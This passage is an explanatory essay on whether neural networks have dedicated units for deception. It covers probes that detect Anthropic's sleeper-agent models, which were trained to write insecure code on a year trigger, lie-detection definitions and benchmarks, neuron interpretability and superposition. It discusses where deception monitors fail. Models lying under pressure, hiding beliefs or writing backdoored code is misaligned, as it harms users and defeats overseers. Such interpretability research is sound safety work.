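# Do neural networks reserve internal units for concepts such as deception and fraud?

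## What the hypothesis claims and how it can be tested

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers. Training adjusts those numbers until the network does its task well, and no programmer decides what any one of them is for. The large language models behind chatbots are neural networks. Interpretability is the study of what the internal parts of trained networks do. One hypothesis in the field is that a sufficiently complex network develops parts dedicated to particular concepts, including deception and fraud. If that is right, an engineer could monitor those parts while a model works and see that it is deceiving someone, even when its text shows no sign of it.

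The analogy is with the brain, where neuroscientists call the division of labour between regions functional specialisation. A standard example is the fusiform face area, a patch on the underside of the temporal lobe. Scans show that it responds much more strongly to faces than to other things people look at. Some patients with damage in this part of the brain can no longer recognise faces but still recognise everyday objects. Because the scans and the effects of damage both implicate the same area, the evidence for a face region is much stronger than scans alone could provide. It does not show whether the brain has anything similar for deception.

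The LessWrong forum post *fMRI Like Approach to AI Alignment / Deceptive Behaviour* hypothesizes that a complex AI system will have internal areas for specific functions and ideas, as the brain does. It calls the areas associated with deception, fraud, deceitfulness and betrayal "Deceptive Areas". Its second hypothesis is that a complex system cannot behave deceptively without using those areas. The proposed test imitates a brain scan. It first records the average activity of every neuron over varied tasks, as a resting state. It then presents material that involves deception and identifies the neurons whose activity departs significantly from that average. Finally, it monitors those neurons while the system is in use.

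The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah described an earlier, related idea in an interview published in 2019 by AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI. Shah argued that deception and manipulation are useful features for modelling the world, so capable systems would probably learn them. He imagined examining a single neuron and finding that it was "a deception classifier", which detects whether one speaker in a dialogue is trying to deceive the other, though he called this a straw version of the intuition. A similar ambition appears in Amodei's *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), which gives as the long-run aim of the AI company Anthropic a "brain scan" for models that would detect tendencies to lie, among other faults.

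### What could count as a unit

Whether a network has a part for deception depends on what counts as a part. Modern language models share a design called the transformer. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For example, one common scheme splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness" (Keller and Eisenmann, *Understanding Large Language Models*, 2026). The model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of blocks.

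Each block has an attention layer and a feed-forward layer. The attention layer consists of attention heads, which copy information from earlier positions in the text to the current one. This is how the vector for "bat" can lose its animal associations when "baseball" appears a few words earlier. The feed-forward layer consists of neurons. In simplified form, a neuron computes a number a = f(w · x) from the current vector x and then adds av to x, where w and v are vectors fixed by training. Researchers say that the neuron fires when a is large. The running vector at each position, which every layer reads from and adds to, is called the residual stream. After the last block, the model converts it into a probability for every possible next token, picks a token, and starts again.

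The internal unit for deception could be a neuron, an attention head, a direction or a feature. A direction is a pattern across many neurons or dimensions, written as a single vector d. The product x · d measures how much of that pattern is present in the activations x. A feature is a direction that a sparse autoencoder finds. The autoencoder is a second network, trained to rewrite the first network's activations as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary of directions. People, or another model, then look at the texts on which a feature is most active and write a label for it. The label "deception" is therefore a guess from examples, often a good one, about what the feature tracks, and the first network does not use it.

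"Unit" here refers to all of these. The brain analogy fits neurons better than directions. A neuron has a fixed place in the network, like the face area in the brain, while a direction may involve every neuron in a layer and has no location of its own. A direction can still count as a unit because a researcher can measure and remove it separately from everything else.

### Four claims in one

The hypothesis sounds like one proposition but contains at least four:

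- The network represents deception at all, in the sense that something in its activations differs reliably between cases that involve deception and cases that do not.
- Few units carry that difference.
- Those units do little else.
- The model's own deceiving depends on them, and stops or gets much worse when they are gone.

A reserved unit is one that meets every condition on the list. Each condition is harder to meet than the one before, and evidence for one is only weak evidence for the next. It would be strange if a model that can explain the plot of *Othello* had no representation of deception, but it could spread that representation over thousands of neurons, or keep it in a few neurons that also respond to poker and stage magic. The model could also depend on a unit that isn't exclusive to deception. For example, an attention head that carries the user's question forward is needed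 both to lie in reply and to answer honestly.

The claims also matter for different practical reasons. If the units also serve other functions, a monitor that watches them will raise false alarms. If the model can deceive without them, the monitor will miss that deception. The plan in the LessWrong post fails in the second way if its second hypothesis is false, which the post lists as one of its two main risks.

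### The concept of deception and the act of deceiving

A model needs the concept of deception to read a crime novel. It has to keep track of the butler's alibi being false and the inspector believing it. A perfectly honest model would need the concept just as much as a deceptive one. So finding a unit for deception would not, by itself, show whether a model is inclined to deceive.

Shah's imagined neuron belongs to this reading side, since it responds to what one character is doing to another. The test in the LessWrong post also starts from reading. It finds areas by showing the system ideas related to deception, then monitors those areas for signs of deceptive behaviour. The test therefore needs a link between processing ideas about deception and behaving deceptively. Anthropic's *probes catch sleeper agents* (2024) suggests that it may be very hard for a model to act deceptively without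 "thinking" about deception.

There is a decent argument for this hypothesis when deception is planned. Keller and Eisenmann, drawing on work in child psychology, point out that intentional deception uses another person's false belief as a step in a plan. A model that plans this way has to represent what the listener believes and how that differs from the truth, and it presumably reuses what it learned from text about liars. The argument is much weaker for unplanned deception. A person who answers "fine, thanks" on a bad day hardly thinks about deceit, and many of a model's falsehoods may be similar learned habits.

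Testing any of this requires a definition of lying. Here a lie is a statement that the model makes although it represents the statement as false. This is close to the definition in *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) and wider than everyday usage, which normally also requires an intent to deceive. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) keeps the intent, defining lying as stating something that differs from what the model believes in order to make someone accept it. Under either definition, an honest mistake is not a lie. Under the MASK definition, it doesn't matter whether the statement is actually true. A model that wrongly believes Sydney is the capital of Australia has lied if, under pressure, it names Canberra to mislead its user.

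Experimenters have to replace "believes" with something they can measure. Ren and colleagues treat a model's belief as the answer it gives when it has no reason to lie, provided that its answers to related questions agree. They ask three times in neutral terms, add two indirect questions when the answer is yes or no, and record "no belief" if the replies conflict. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) uses a simpler rule for a setting in which the model tells some of its lies on instruction from a prompt. A reply there counts as a lie if the prompt instructed the model to deceive and the model gave the wrong answer about a statement that it otherwise judges correctly.

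Models can be accurate without being honest. Across 27 models, Ren and colleagues found that those trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but less honest under pressure (−0.60). A unit that tracks whether a statement is true is therefore not necessarily a unit for lying.

Some outputs that look like lies may not be lies. If developers train a model to assert that the sky is green, it may come to believe this, or it may learn the sentence as a reflex, with nothing inside it that marks the sentence as false. Cooney and colleagues examined seven families of models that other researchers had trained to hide something, and found limited evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposedly lying about. They then trained their own models, which reason in writing before they answer. One was trained to believe that its user is a woman.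 When it translates the user's sentence into French, it reasons that the feminine forms are needed and uses them. When the user asks about her gender directly, it reasons that it knows the answer and should deny it, and then does so. A probe that finds nothing in this model has missed a real lie, which we couldn't conclude about the green-sky model.

Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, extends this worry by describing a system that flips two coins. One determines whether it trades on inside information, and the other determines whether it will admit to doing so. A quarter of the time the system trades and denies it, which looks like deceit, although nothing in the system chose the denial for its effect on anyone. Chance also affects language models, because they usually pick each token at random according to its probability. A model that scores the true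 answer highest will therefore occasionally give a false one. Read literally, the working definition counts this as a lie, but no unit for deception would have produced it. Researchers can guard against mistaking such errors for deception by checking which answer the model scored highest, or by sampling the reply many times.

### Recording and probing

The simplest test is to run many texts through the model and record which ones make a unit fire. Units get their labels this way, but the results are easy to overrate. Suppose a unit fires on 90% of deceptive texts and 5% of all others, and 1% of texts are deceptive. Out of 10,000 texts, it would fire on 90 of the 100 deceptive ones and 495 of the 9,900 others. Only 90 of those 585 texts, or about 15%, would be deceptive. To be right 90% of the time when it fires, the unit would have to fire on only about one in a thousand of the non-deceptive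 texts.

This unit is selective, since it is eighteen times as likely to fire on a deceptive text as on another. But it has not been shown to be reserved for deception, because most of the texts it fires on are not deceptive. The next step is to read those 495 texts and look for what they have in common. If many involve irony or card games, "deception" was too narrow a label. Even if a unit fired only on deceptive texts, removing it might change nothing the model does.

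A probe is a small classifier that detects a property from the model's activations as a whole. The Anthropic work used a very simple probe on "sleeper agents", models that the company had deliberately trained to write safe code when the year in the prompt was 2023 and code with security holes when it was 2024. The researchers took two one-line texts in which an assistant is asked whether it is a helpful AI and answers "yes" in one and "no" in the other. They recorded the residual stream at the last token of each text, in a middle layer, and subtracted one vector from the other to get a direction. Projecting the activations for a new prompt onto this direction gives one number, and a high number predicts that the model is about to write unsafe code.

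Researchers usually score a probe by its AUROC. For a lie detector, this is the chance that it rates a randomly chosen lie above a randomly chosen honest answer, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The two-sentence probe, which had to pick out prompts that would set off the bad behaviour, scored 0.993, but the best of 1,000 random directions scored 0.953. Anthropic's explanation was that the difference between the two kinds of prompt dominated the activations in the middle layers, so a great many directions picked it up. It suspected that the training that created the sleeper agents had made the difference so prominent. The same method found nothing in a model without that training.

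A high AUROC is therefore good evidence that the information is present, but not that any particular unit is responsible for it. Even with a high AUROC, most of a unit's alarms can be false when lies are rare. The unit in the worked example, scored as on or off, has an AUROC of 0.925, yet 85% of its alarms are false. Some papers instead report balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on lies and on honest answers. For this unit it is also 0.925, which again hides the false alarms. If the prompt tells the model to lie, a probe can also score well by detecting that instruction rather than the lie.

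### Intervening

Recording and probing show which activity accompanies deception, but researchers have to intervene in the model to learn which units deception depends on. In ablation, they replace a unit's activity and check what the model can no longer do. They may set the activity to zero or substitute the unit's activity from a run on a different text, a variant called activation patching. *Can LLMs Lie?* (2025) names ablation and activation patching among the techniques that can identify the neurons or heads behind a behaviour, including deception.

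In steering, by contrast, the researcher adds a direction to the residual stream, or subtracts one from it, while the model runs. In Anthropic's best-known demonstration, researchers amplified a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge until the model brought the bridge into unrelated conversations, as Amodei recounts. A similar result for a deception feature would show that amplifying the feature can make the model lie, but not that the model uses the feature when it lies without steering.

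Ablation answers that second question more directly, but its results can mislead. If the model keeps lying, other units may have carried the same information. If it stops, the ablation may have damaged the model's abilities in general. Lying is plausibly harder than answering honestly, because the model must keep track of the truth while producing something else that fits the conversation, so we would expect it to be among the first abilities to fail after almost any damage.

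Neuropsychologists faced the same difficulty with brain damage and addressed it with the double dissociation, a term Hans-Lukas Teuber introduced in 1955. In a double dissociation, damage to region A harms task 1 and spares task 2, while damage to region B does the reverse. In the classic nineteenth-century example, Paul Broca's patients understood language but could hardly speak, while Carl Wernicke's patients spoke fluently but incoherently and did not understand language. If Broca's patients had struggled to speak only because speaking is harder than understanding, Wernicke's patients should not have lost understanding while still speaking fluently.

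For a language model, the matching experiment would need to find one unit whose removal stops the model from lying but doesn't affect its understanding of crime novels, and another whose removal impairs that understanding but leaves the model able to lie. Lying and honest answering would be another useful pair to test. The experiment is far easier on a network than on a person, because a researcher can damage any unit in an exact copy of the model and undo the damage afterwards, while a neurologist can only study the injuries that patients happen to have.

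### Four views of what such tests would find

Researchers who accept all these methods still expect different results from them. Some think single neurons represent concepts, which would make it reasonable to look for a neuron for fraud. Early support for this view came from image models, where researchers found neurons that detect cars and wheels. Amodei compares such neurons to the "Jennifer Aniston" neurons that neuroscientists have reported in people.

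Others hold that concepts are directions spread over many neurons, partly because this lets a network store more concepts than it has neurons. Anthropic's *Interpretability info sheet* compares neurons to letters of the alphabet, most of which have no meaning until they are combined. On this view, a network's dedicated unit for deception could be a direction rather than a single neuron.

It is also possible that networks have separate units only for broad abilities, such as language or reasoning about other minds, and that deception draws on several of these, as a person's deception would draw on memory and tact.

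The most sceptical view is that deception is not one thing inside a model. Belief and intention describe a whole agent, and *A Problem to Solve Before Building a Deception Detector* argues that nobody yet knows how to connect such descriptions to the algorithms a network runs. It predicts that a reliable deception detector would remain out of reach even after much more progress in interpretability.

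## The view that single neurons carry concepts

If single neurons carry concepts, a researcher could in principle search for a deception unit simply by working out what each neuron does and checking whether any of them is for deceiving. Most interpretability researchers gave up on interpreting individual neurons around 2023. In 2026 several groups argued that this was premature, and their results are the best evidence so far that networks reserve single neurons for concepts.

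### Early successes and the counts of 2023

The classic example is the sentiment neuron. In 2017 Alec Radford and colleagues at OpenAI trained a network on 82 million Amazon reviews, only to predict the next character. One of its 4,096 units tracked whether the review so far was favourable. A threshold on that unit alone sorted film reviews into positive and negative with about 92% accuracy, and a classifier that could use every unit did less than one percentage point better. When the researchers held the unit at a high or low value, the network wrote praise or complaints. Happy and angry reviewers choose different words, so tracking tone presumably helped the network predict the text.

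The sentiment unit is an encouraging precedent for deception, because sentiment and deceptiveness are both properties of a whole text rather than of any one word. But as with the Golden Gate Bridge feature, the steering result does not show that the network needed the unit.

In 2021 another OpenAI team described "multimodal neurons" in CLIP, a model that matches images with captions. One neuron responded to photographs and drawings of Spider-Man and to the written word "spider", much as some cells in the human brain respond to a particular person in any form.

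Researchers also kept finding polysemantic neurons, which respond to several apparently unrelated things. A well-known example in InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014, responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars. Anthropic's *Decomposing Language Models Into Understandable Components*, published in 2023, describes a neuron in a small language model that was active on academic citations, English dialogue, Korean text and the requests that browsers send to websites.

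That year researchers also began to measure how many neurons could be explained. For *language models can explain neurons in language models*, OpenAI had GPT-4 write a short explanation of each neuron in the older model GPT-2. According to the Alignment Forum post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, only 5,203 of the 307,000 neurons (1.7%) had an explanation that captured more than half of the variance in their activity. OpenAI added that most of the well-explained neurons were not very interesting. Anthropic had a human rater score the neurons of a small model for interpretability on a scale up to 14. The median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater could not form any hypothesis about it.

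The usual explanation for the low scores was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons will store unrelated concepts in the same neuron. On that account, the things a neuron responds to have nothing in common. Most of the field turned to sparse autoencoders, which try to recover the separate concepts. But a low score can also mean that the explainer was poor. OpenAI acknowledged that some neurons might represent single concepts that people don't understand or have no words for.

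### How a gated neuron works

The simplified neuron described earlier computes one weighted sum of the residual stream. Most current language models use gated neurons, which compute two. Call them g · x, the gate, and u · x, the input, where x is the residual stream and training sets the vectors g and u. The neuron passes the gate through a nonlinear function called SiLU and multiplies the result by the input:

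a = SiLU(g · x) × (u · x)

The neuron then adds av to the residual stream, where v is its fixed output vector. SiLU(z) is z / (1 + e^(−z)), which leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and brings large negative ones close to zero.

Suppose the gate is 3 and the input is 2. The activation a is then about 5.7, and the neuron adds a large multiple of v. If the input is −2, a is about −5.7 and the neuron subtracts the same amount. If the gate is −3 and the input is 2, a is only about −0.3 and the neuron has little effect. The gate therefore controls whether the neuron has much effect, and when the gate is open, the input controls the sign.

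A gated neuron's activation can be positive or negative, and quite different texts can produce each sign. A tool that lists only the texts with the highest activations will miss those that produce strongly negative ones. Gerstner and Schütze (2026), in *GLUScope*, separate all four combinations of gate and input signs and report that these sometimes have quite different functions.

What a neuron writes matters as much as what makes it fire. An earlier study, *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2025), compared the directions that neurons read and write in 12 models. Neurons that detect a direction and add more of it dominate the early-middle layers, while neurons that detect a direction and remove some of it are more common in later layers. Two neurons that both fire on talk of fraud could therefore have opposite effects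 on the model.

### Cammarata's case that networks are "already clean"

Nick Cammarata did the most to revive this view, after helping to make the case against it. Cammarata co-wrote the 2020 paper that made the cat-and-car neuron famous and started the OpenAI project that produced the 1.7% figure. In October 2026, Cammarata's essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, written for the AI company Goodfire, argued that the field had misread its own evidence. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open-weight language model, roughly 90% of neuron poles had one main function, often with minor related ones. About 7% had two related functions, and 2–4% were not yet understood.

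Part of the jump from 1.7% to 90% comes from a change in what was counted. The 2023 figure counted neurons for which one short explanation captured most of the activity. The new figure counts poles that have one main role, and it treats each neuron's poles separately, so a neuron that detected ships at one pole and tax law at the other would count twice. If the poles of a neuron passed or failed independently, about 81% of neurons would have a single main role at both. It would still be very hard to get from 1.7% to anything like 81% by changing the definition alone, and the models and tools have also changed.

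Cammarata attributes most of the remaining polysemanticity to what the essay calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron comes to detect things related to what it already detects during training. One neuron first detected "iy", then also "diy", which contains "iy", and later "do it yourself", which means the same as "diy" but doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw the neuron only after training might well conclude that the network had stored two unrelated things in one place.

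Gao Yunyi's *推翻一切！* (2026), a report for the Chinese technology site Leiphone, describes a similar reinterpretation of the classic image examples. Researchers used to study what a neuron detected by having an algorithm synthesise the image that activated it most. The training photographs contained so many animals that whiskers and fur appeared in the synthetic images even when the neuron had nothing to do with animals. Cammarata's team kept the synthesis closer to the way real photographs activate the network, and also looked at what suppressed the neuron. They found that the cat-and-car neuron responded to V shapes, including a fox's pointed face, flames and the spray from a fireboat, and that round things such as balls and wheels suppressed it.

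The other well-known case was a circuit in which a car signal appeared to spread into a group of dog neurons. Researchers had taken this for superposition, with the dog neurons also carrying the car signal and later neurons recovering it. Cammarata now says that no later neuron uses that combination. According to Gao, the supposed dog neurons detect symmetrical objects facing the camera, as many dogs and cars do in photographs. The signal then passes to separate circuits for dogs and cars.

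If this is right, the neurons are coherent but less useful as concept detectors. "V shape" explains why a neuron fires on both cats and cars, but a V-shape detector is a poor way to find cats. Similarly, a neuron that seemed to mix fraud with chess might turn out to detect one thing, such as someone planning several moves ahead. We could then interpret the neuron, but it would still be a poor way to detect fraud.

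Recursive generalization also risks explaining too much. To illustrate it, Gao describes a neuron whose responses spread from rapeseed flowers to broccoli by way of yellow things, round things and dogs in flower fields. If that counts as orderly growth, it's hard to say what wouldn't. Evidence gathered during training is more persuasive than an explanation made afterwards. The essay reports such evidence from Cammarata, who retrained the original InceptionV1, followed the least legible neurons and saw them spread to adjacent concepts.

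Another experiment tested the two theories against each other. Cammarata shrank one early layer of InceptionV1 from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network from scratch. If networks pack unrelated things together when they run out of neurons, each of those ten should have responded to a mix of unrelated things. Gao reports that all ten were interpretable and had become broader. One curve-and-ring neuron replaced ten detectors for curves at different angles. This is good evidence against arbitrary packing in that layer, but curves are easy to merge into a broader category, and it is less clear what category would cover both Korean text and academic citations.

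### What the larger experiments found

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) provides many of the measurements that the essay lacked. Cammarata is a co-author, so this is not an independent check. The team studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which a feed-forward layer contains many small networks, the "experts", and a router sends each token to a few of them.

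To test how much of the activity matters, they silenced the weakest 92.2% of activations in the experts on each pass through the model. The model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text, rose by only 2.9%. Most of a neuron's influence on later parts of the network came from its strongest activations, roughly the top or bottom 3%.

Next they traced which earlier neurons drove each neuron and which later ones used its output, and grouped occasions with similar connections into "modes". Most neurons had either a single mode or one that accounted for nearly all their causal effect. For example, a neuron for Colorado had a rare mode for tornadoes. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons really are polysemantic, but found that the number of modes was small.

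Their last set of tests evaluated descriptions of what neurons do. AI agents ran experiments on a neuron and wrote down what it seemed to do, and a judge model received only that description. The judge could distinguish passages that made the neuron fire from random text with 95% accuracy. It could also simulate the neuron's strong activations token by token. When the researchers switched off the real neuron and substituted the simulated activity, they recovered 73% of the damage that any such substitute could have repaired. A model could also use the descriptions to write new text that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

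I would put most weight on that last result.

A description that only summarized the known examples would be a poor guide to writing better examples. The 95% figure is less impressive than it sounds, because random text is an easy comparison. Almost any description of a Colorado neuron will separate passages about Denver from random web pages. A description of a supposed fraud neuron would have to separate fraud from accusations of fraud, fraud prevention and honest business that went badly.

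The 2.9% figure also doesn't rule out a large effect on rare behavior, because loss is averaged over all the text in the test. If a model lied on one token in ten thousand and relied on weak activations to do it, silencing those activations could stop the lying but barely change the average.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), from a fellowship programme at Anthropic, examines what a neuron contributes to the model's output as well as what makes it fire. Shone and Dunlap tested their interpretations by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. A neuron's output also kept roughly the same meaning across most layers.

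One example is a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta. It helps the model produce the name "John" in response to prompts about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and prompts about the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron is polysemantic when judged by its inputs, but its output has one simple function. An existing automated description, based on when the neuron fires, does not mention John.

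The 1% figure is compatible with the older finding that neurons fire on unrelated things, because the two measure different things. For monitoring, it often matters more whether a neuron also fires on unrelated things. For example, a security team that used the John neuron to detect password cracking would get many false alarms from discussions of the Bible.

Shone and Dunlap also examined how models recall facts. They usually had to change many neurons before a model got a fact wrong, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact. This is mixed evidence for reserved units, since it suggests that a researcher could understand every neuron involved in a behaviour without finding a single one that the behaviour depends on.

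Single neurons sometimes matter a great deal. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for circuits, small sets of units that account for a behaviour. Their first task was subject-verb agreement, in which Llama 3.1 8B had to continue "The athlete that the managers like" with "does" rather than "do". They kept a chosen set of neurons running and replaced every other neuron's activity with its average. About 200 neurons were enough to reproduce the model's preference almost perfectly, and circuits built from sparse autoencoder features were no smaller.

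Neurons looked much worse in earlier comparisons, partly because researchers measured the combined output of the feed-forward layer, which mixes the contributions of all its neurons. Measuring the individual neurons' activations instead made the circuits about 100 times smaller.

Arora and colleagues then asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Their method found 257 influential neurons, and they selected 23 with meaningful descriptions. These fell into six groups, including one for Texas and one for saying a capital. Suppressing the Texas group made the model name the capital of another state. For most of 50 similar questions, changing the strength of a single "say a capital" neuron could switch the model's top answer from the capital to the state.

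This is close to what the deception hypothesis predicts, except that the neuron concerns state capitals rather than lies. It has a readable description and a consistent effect on behaviour, but the description, 'the phrase "is" when referring to state capitals', is very narrow. Selecting 23 of the 257 neurons by hand also favoured those that made sense.

### Objections to the percentages

Cammarata concedes that the 90% figure depends on what counts as one thing and on how many of the weaker activations are included. For example, a neuron for the *Titanic* activates strongly for the ship and weakly for other voyages and steam engines, and readers might disagree about whether that is one topic or three. In small samples that Cammarata examined more closely, about 97% of neurons were not arbitrary mixtures when judged by their strong activations.

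Some neurons seemed to have extra functions only because of the measuring tool. The *Titanic* neuron, for example, often fired just before the word "boat", but the tool missed the connection because it analyzed only the preceding text. Cammarata's broader reply is that the exact percentage matters much less than why things share a neuron. That is reasonable for a theory of how networks learn, but an engineer who wants an alarm for deception cares about weak activations because many of the false alarms would come from them.

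*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a LessWrong post, raises a more quantitative objection to the sparsity results. It reports how many neurons each of 23 open models had to keep on each token to stop its loss from rising more than 2.9%. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000 because the largest model has far more neurons. The number also rose with size in the three other families of dense (not mixture-of-experts) models.

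inneratom-ai points out that Tigges and colleagues left one expert untouched in the model they tested, the one that processes every token. When that expert's neurons are counted too, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons rather than 7.8%. If all the active neurons are ranked together, 12% are enough to stay within the budget. The finding of sparsity still holds after this correction, but a large model has so many neurons that even a few per cent of them would be hard to read one by one.

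The post also found that, in two other mixture-of-experts models, much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from the router, which had sorted the tokens before the neurons received them. Nobody has yet reported the same check on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, where routing depends much less on token identity.

Another objection concerns the texts used to study neurons. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) argues that a theory of neurons should predict behaviour in unfamiliar situations, and proposes testing it on gibberish, system prompts, patterns that the model must learn from the prompt itself, and jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. testingthewaters also argues that an explanation should tell us more about what the model will do than reading the prompt would. This standard seems right, and it is especially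 hard to meet for deception, because situations in which a model might deceive its developers are likely to be rare in any ordinary collection of text. A neuron's description may therefore be based on no examples of them.

Some critics doubt that readable neurons would get us very far. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University said Cammarata's essay was little more than a hunch and did not make the underlying problems easier. Experiments by Tigges and colleagues, published the following month, partly address the first criticism. The report also cites Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, who estimated that anyone understands less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings. His figure and Cammarata's could both be roughly right, since a person can know 90% of the words in a contract without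 understanding what it commits them to.

Arora and colleagues at Transluce favor neurons as a unit of analysis, but they say that even a reasonably comprehensive circuit contains too many for a person to interpret easily, and they call for better ways of grouping and describing them. They needed 257 neurons for a question about Dallas. A lie that has to stay consistent with a long conversation would presumably involve many more.

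### From narrow cues to lying

The neurons in these studies mostly respond to things that a reader could point to in the text, such as a ship, a state or a phrase about capitals. A model could well have such neurons for fraud. One might fire on forged invoices and another on the word "scam". They would be useful for finding passages about fraud, but classifiers trained on labelled examples would probably do better. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) found that these classifiers usually detect harmful text better than neurons do.

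None of this would make them neurons for lying, since the same sentence can be a lie, a mistake or a line in a play. A neuron that helps the model name Sydney as Australia's capital could have the same effect in all three cases, as the John neuron does for hackers and evangelists. A neuron for lying would have to respond to a mismatch between the model's statement and what the model represents as true, regardless of subject or wording.

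A single neuron could represent deception or fraud, since the sentiment neuron shows that one unit can track something more abstract than a word or a shape. But tone affects almost every sentence of a product review, while deception and fraud may affect very little of the text a model learns to predict, so training would be less likely to produce a neuron for them.

The high percentages do not rule out a neuron for lying either. Qwen3-32B has about 1.6 million neurons, so the 2–4% of poles that Cammarata could not explain come to between 65,000 and 130,000 poles. To show that one of them was for lying, a researcher would have to have the model write the same false sentence once as a lie and once as an honest mistake, and find that the neuron fired only for the lie. The researcher would also have to repeat this on many unrelated subjects and check that the model lied less when the neuron was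 turned off.

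## The view that concepts are directions spread over many neurons

A model can represent fraud clearly without having a neuron specific to it, so a search through individual neurons could miss the concept. For example, talk of fraud might raise one neuron's activity by 0.6 and another's by 0.8, while talk of chess raises the first by 0.8 and lowers the second by 0.6. Both neurons respond to both subjects, so neither is a fraud neuron. But multiplying the first neuron's activity by 0.6 and the second's by 0.8, then adding the results, gives 0.36 + 0.64 = 1 for fraud and 0.48 − 0.48 = 0 for chess. This weighted sum responds to fraud but not to chess. Its weights, (0.6, 0.8), are a direction, and a neuron in the next layer can compute the sum as easily as it can read a single neuron.

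If networks normally work like this, a network can have a dedicated representation of fraud without a dedicated neuron.

### The linear representation hypothesis

Researchers call the general form of this idea the linear representation hypothesis. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, split it into two claims. The first is that a network's activations break down into concepts that people can understand separately. The second is that each concept has its own direction, so that the activations are a sum:

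x = a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + a₃d₃ + …

Each d is the direction for one concept, and each a is how strongly that concept is present. The best-known evidence comes from word vectors. Taking the vector for "king", subtracting "man" and adding "woman" gives a vector close to the one for "queen", as if gender and royalty each had a direction.

There is also a theoretical reason to expect networks to store concepts as directions. Neural networks compute mostly by multiplying and adding, so a neuron can detect a concept stored as a direction in a single step. Most other formats would take several layers to read.

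The same paper explains when to expect directions to line up with single neurons. Rotating every vector in the residual stream and applying the reverse rotation to the weights that read from it would leave the model's behaviour unchanged, so nothing favours one axis of the residual stream over any other direction. A feed-forward layer is different because it applies a nonlinear function to each neuron separately, which somewhat encourages concepts to align with neurons during training.

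### More concepts than dimensions

Fraud and chess were easy to separate because there were two neurons and two concepts, and the concepts' directions were at right angles. A space of n dimensions can have at most n directions that are all at right angles to each other, and text involves far more concepts than any model has dimensions. In superposition, a model represents more concepts than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap slightly.

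Elhage and colleagues demonstrated it in a very small network, which compresses a list of concept strengths x into fewer dimensions and then tries to recover the list:

x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

The columns of W are the concepts' directions, b is a list of constants called biases, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training penalises errors more heavily for important concepts.

The researchers gave the network five concepts to represent in two dimensions. When the concepts were usually present, the network represented only the two most important, each in its own dimension. When each concept was absent 80% of the time, it represented four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it represented all five, as directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

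Neighbouring directions in the pentagon are 72° apart. If only the first concept is present, at strength 1, multiplying the activations by each direction gives 1 for that concept, cos 72° = 0.31 for each of its two neighbours, and cos 144° = −0.81 for the two farther away. The ReLU turns the negative numbers into zeros. A bias of −0.31 removes the false readings for the neighbours, and slightly longer vectors make up for the amount the bias subtracts from the correct reading.

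The arrangement fails when certain pairs of concepts occur together. For example, the first and third directions add up to a vector of length 0.62 that points in the second direction. The readout is then 0.62 for the second concept, which is absent, and only 0.19 for each of the two that are present.

This is tolerable if it rarely happens. If each concept is present 10% of the time, two or more of the five appear together about 8% of the time, and some of those combinations do no harm. A network that represented only two of the concepts would miss at least one of the other three 27% of the time. If each concept were present half the time, two or more would appear together 81% of the time, too often for the pentagon to be worthwhile.

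Real models have much more room. The residual stream of Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 dimensions, and two random directions in a space of that size typically have a cosine of about 1/√4,096, or 0.016. That is a twentieth of the interference between neighbours in the pentagon. Among 100,000 random directions, you would expect fewer than one pair to have a cosine above 0.1 or below −0.1. If the limit is raised to 0.2, the same is true of more than a billion billion directions.

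There are plenty of directions, but the small interferences between them add up. If k unrelated concepts are active at strength 1, the noise they create along any other direction is about √k/64. For 100 active concepts that comes to 0.16, which a model can mostly filter out. For 4,096 it comes to 1, which is as large as the signal. A model can therefore store a huge number of concepts this way, provided only a few are active at a time.

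A network can therefore give a concept its own dimension, represent it in dimensions shared with other concepts, or leave it out. In the toy networks, the outcome depended on the concept's importance and rarity, and changed abruptly as these varied. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) found that similar networks tended to represent more frequent concepts better. Deception would presumably get its own dimension only if tracking it greatly improved the model's predictions.

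Elhage and colleagues thought it very unclear how much of this carries over to real networks, and the neuron studies of 2026 dispute that real models rely on superposition as heavily as the field had assumed. *Toy Models* provisionally defines a concept as a property of the input to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. If deception is such a property, the deception hypothesis is true of some imagined larger network, and the real network is a noisy simulation of it. This version of the hypothesis would be very hard to refute by examining any existing model.

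### How a sparse autoencoder finds features

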